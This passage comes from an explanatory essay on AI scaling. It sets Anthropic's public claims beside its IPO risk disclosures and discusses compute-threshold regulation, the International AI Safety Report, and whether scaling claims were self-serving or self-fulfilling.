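The passages most relevant to scaling concern future models. Anthropic warned that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. This matches what Amodei told Patel in 2023 but is hard to reconcile with Altman's "shocking degree of precision". Anthropic also listed the risk that new models could arrive too quickly for it to have time to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A slowdown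 would hurt the company too. Anthropic warned that the differences between advanced models may narrow, and Yeni Şafak reported that more than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old.

Anthropic's business plan depends on continued gains. Mowshowitz reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his September essay, Amodei had given the same process as his main reason for slowing the whole industry down. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic believes it must keep racing until everyone agrees to slow down, which is how Mowshowitz reads the filing. But an investor who read only the essay might not have guessed that Anthropic's plan relied on the process Amodei was warning about.

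| Subject | Anthropic's leaders in interviews and essays | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Amodei is "one of the most bullish" about fast gains | New models may come too fast to evaluate; safety measures could slow gains relative to rivals |
| AI that builds AI | A reason to slow the industry | The core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Predicting abilities | Very hard for particular abilities | Some may appear only after release |
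| Catastrophe | Amodei's odds that AI destroys humanity are 10 to 25 per cent | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

Amodei called himself bullish in a 2025 interview with Big Technology, *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports his odds and the filing's warning. The interviews and the filing agree on most of these subjects, but the interviews are more definite. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. The filing is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders privately expect AI to stall, because a company that expected a stall would have had to disclose it and would probably not have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

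The figures give mixed support to SiliconANGLE's warning about rising unit costs. Anthropic's spending on computing power fell from 251 per cent of sales in early 2025 to 48 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the opposite of what the columnist expects. But Hindustan Times also reports that Anthropic is paying more for scarce chips, including about $3.1 billion a month to SpaceX. Over three months, that contract alone would take more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

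### Training compute becomes a legal test

Lawmakers needed a way to pick out powerful models before anyone knew what they could do. Tests of ability come after the money is spent, and developers and regulators can argue about the results. A developer knows its training compute in advance and can report it as one number. A high compute threshold also exempts universities and small companies, which cannot afford training runs that large.

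The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

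These rules assume that models trained with much more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Both assumptions were reasonable in 2023, when the best models were also among the largest. The rules don't depend on other parts of the scaling argument, such as a particular exponent or the absence of a ceiling.

Better methods have since weakened the link between training compute and ability. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later, less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below 10^26, which is why McCandlish's call for a threshold of 10^25 matters. A threshold on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, which explains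 much of the difference between GPT-4o and o1.

Critics anticipated some of this. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed threshold. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill partly because he thought a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters of thresholds such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered that compute should serve only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer testing. That defence still works if regulators keep lowering the threshold or also use other criteria, because the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year.

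Pachocki's proposed limits on loss would solve part of this problem, because they would apply to a developer that reached the same loss with less compute. They would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also commissioned a review of the science, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. More than 100 experts helped to write or guide it, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations. In the second edition, from February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues accept the trend claim. They write that more computing power in initial training continues to improve models, and that a growing share of the gains comes from later techniques.

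They consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely. They also warn of diminishing economic returns. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing, and the next generation might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue fell short of expectations, companies could cut investment sharply.

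They write that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but elsewhere that the current trend of fivefold growth a year would bring a 3,000-fold increase. The first figure equals three years of growth at that rate, and the second equals five. Starting from Grok 4, a 3,000-fold increase would give a run of about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, more than seven times what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The lower figure is safer, and it implies that the trend will slow before the end of the decade.

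Some of the review was out of date when it appeared. It gave just over two hours as the length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that same month was 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. This is hard to avoid in a slow, careful review of a fast-moving field, but a minister who relied on it would have underestimated the technology.

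In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that progress in the next few years would compress six years of advances into two, a threefold acceleration. Skilled general forecasters gave 8 per cent. By October 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, with threefold at the top of its plausible range. This is only a partial test of the forecast, because it covers one company and uses a different measure, but the general forecasters' 8 per cent now looks low.

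### Did the claims serve the people making them?

Critics charge that developers talked up scaling because they needed money for it. The charge is consistent with the speakers' financial interests, since Altman published his September 2024 essay during a funding round, Huang sells the chips, and Scott's employer rents them out. In 2026 the research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's share sale "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility", according to Yeni Şafak.

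Some of the money also circulates between Anthropic and its business partners. Google and Amazon are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The New Republic reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and both also sell it computing power. When a company's customers are also its suppliers, its sales are weaker evidence that outsiders value the product.

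Developers can reasonably reply that Kaplan and Amodei published their curves in 2020, when far less money was at stake, and included the evidence for diminishing returns. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so customers had paid for most of its spending. The Irish Times remarks that start-ups often make bold claims about the future but don't usually commit this much money to them. Such commitments are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, but weaker evidence that they are right, because lenders, suppliers and new shareholders would bear much of the loss if they are wrong.

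A subtler charge is that the claims were self-fulfilling. People often describe Moore's law this way. Gordon Moore noticed a trend in the number of components on a chip, and the industry then turned it into a schedule. Chip makers and their suppliers planned for the next doubling, assuming everyone else would be ready for it, and put in whatever effort it took. Mukunda cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, who found that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

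The growth in training compute that OpenAI charted in 2018 could be self-fulfilling, because it depended on what companies chose to spend. If investors believe that compute will keep growing, they pay for data centres and it does. Belief does not affect a model's loss in this way. Enthusiasm could not have made Marin's model reach the loss its team had registered in advance, and Chinchilla showed that the 2020 advice on model size was wrong even though people had trusted it for two years.

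Belief in scaling may still have helped make it look like the only method that works, because money and talent went to large transformers and other approaches had less chance to show what they could do. Nobody knows how well those approaches would have done with the same budget. The researchers who told AAAI that current approaches won't reach AGI may have these alternatives in mind.

The scaling predictions depend on investment, so they could also fail for financial reasons. If Anthropic's growth stays near 4 per cent a month, it may struggle to pay for the computing power it has ordered, leaving its suppliers with data centres built for a customer that can't afford them. The International Monetary Fund fears what Yeni Şafak calls a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay, and promised revenue that never arrives. Training compute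 would then stop growing fourfold a year, even if loss still fell with scale exactly as predicted.
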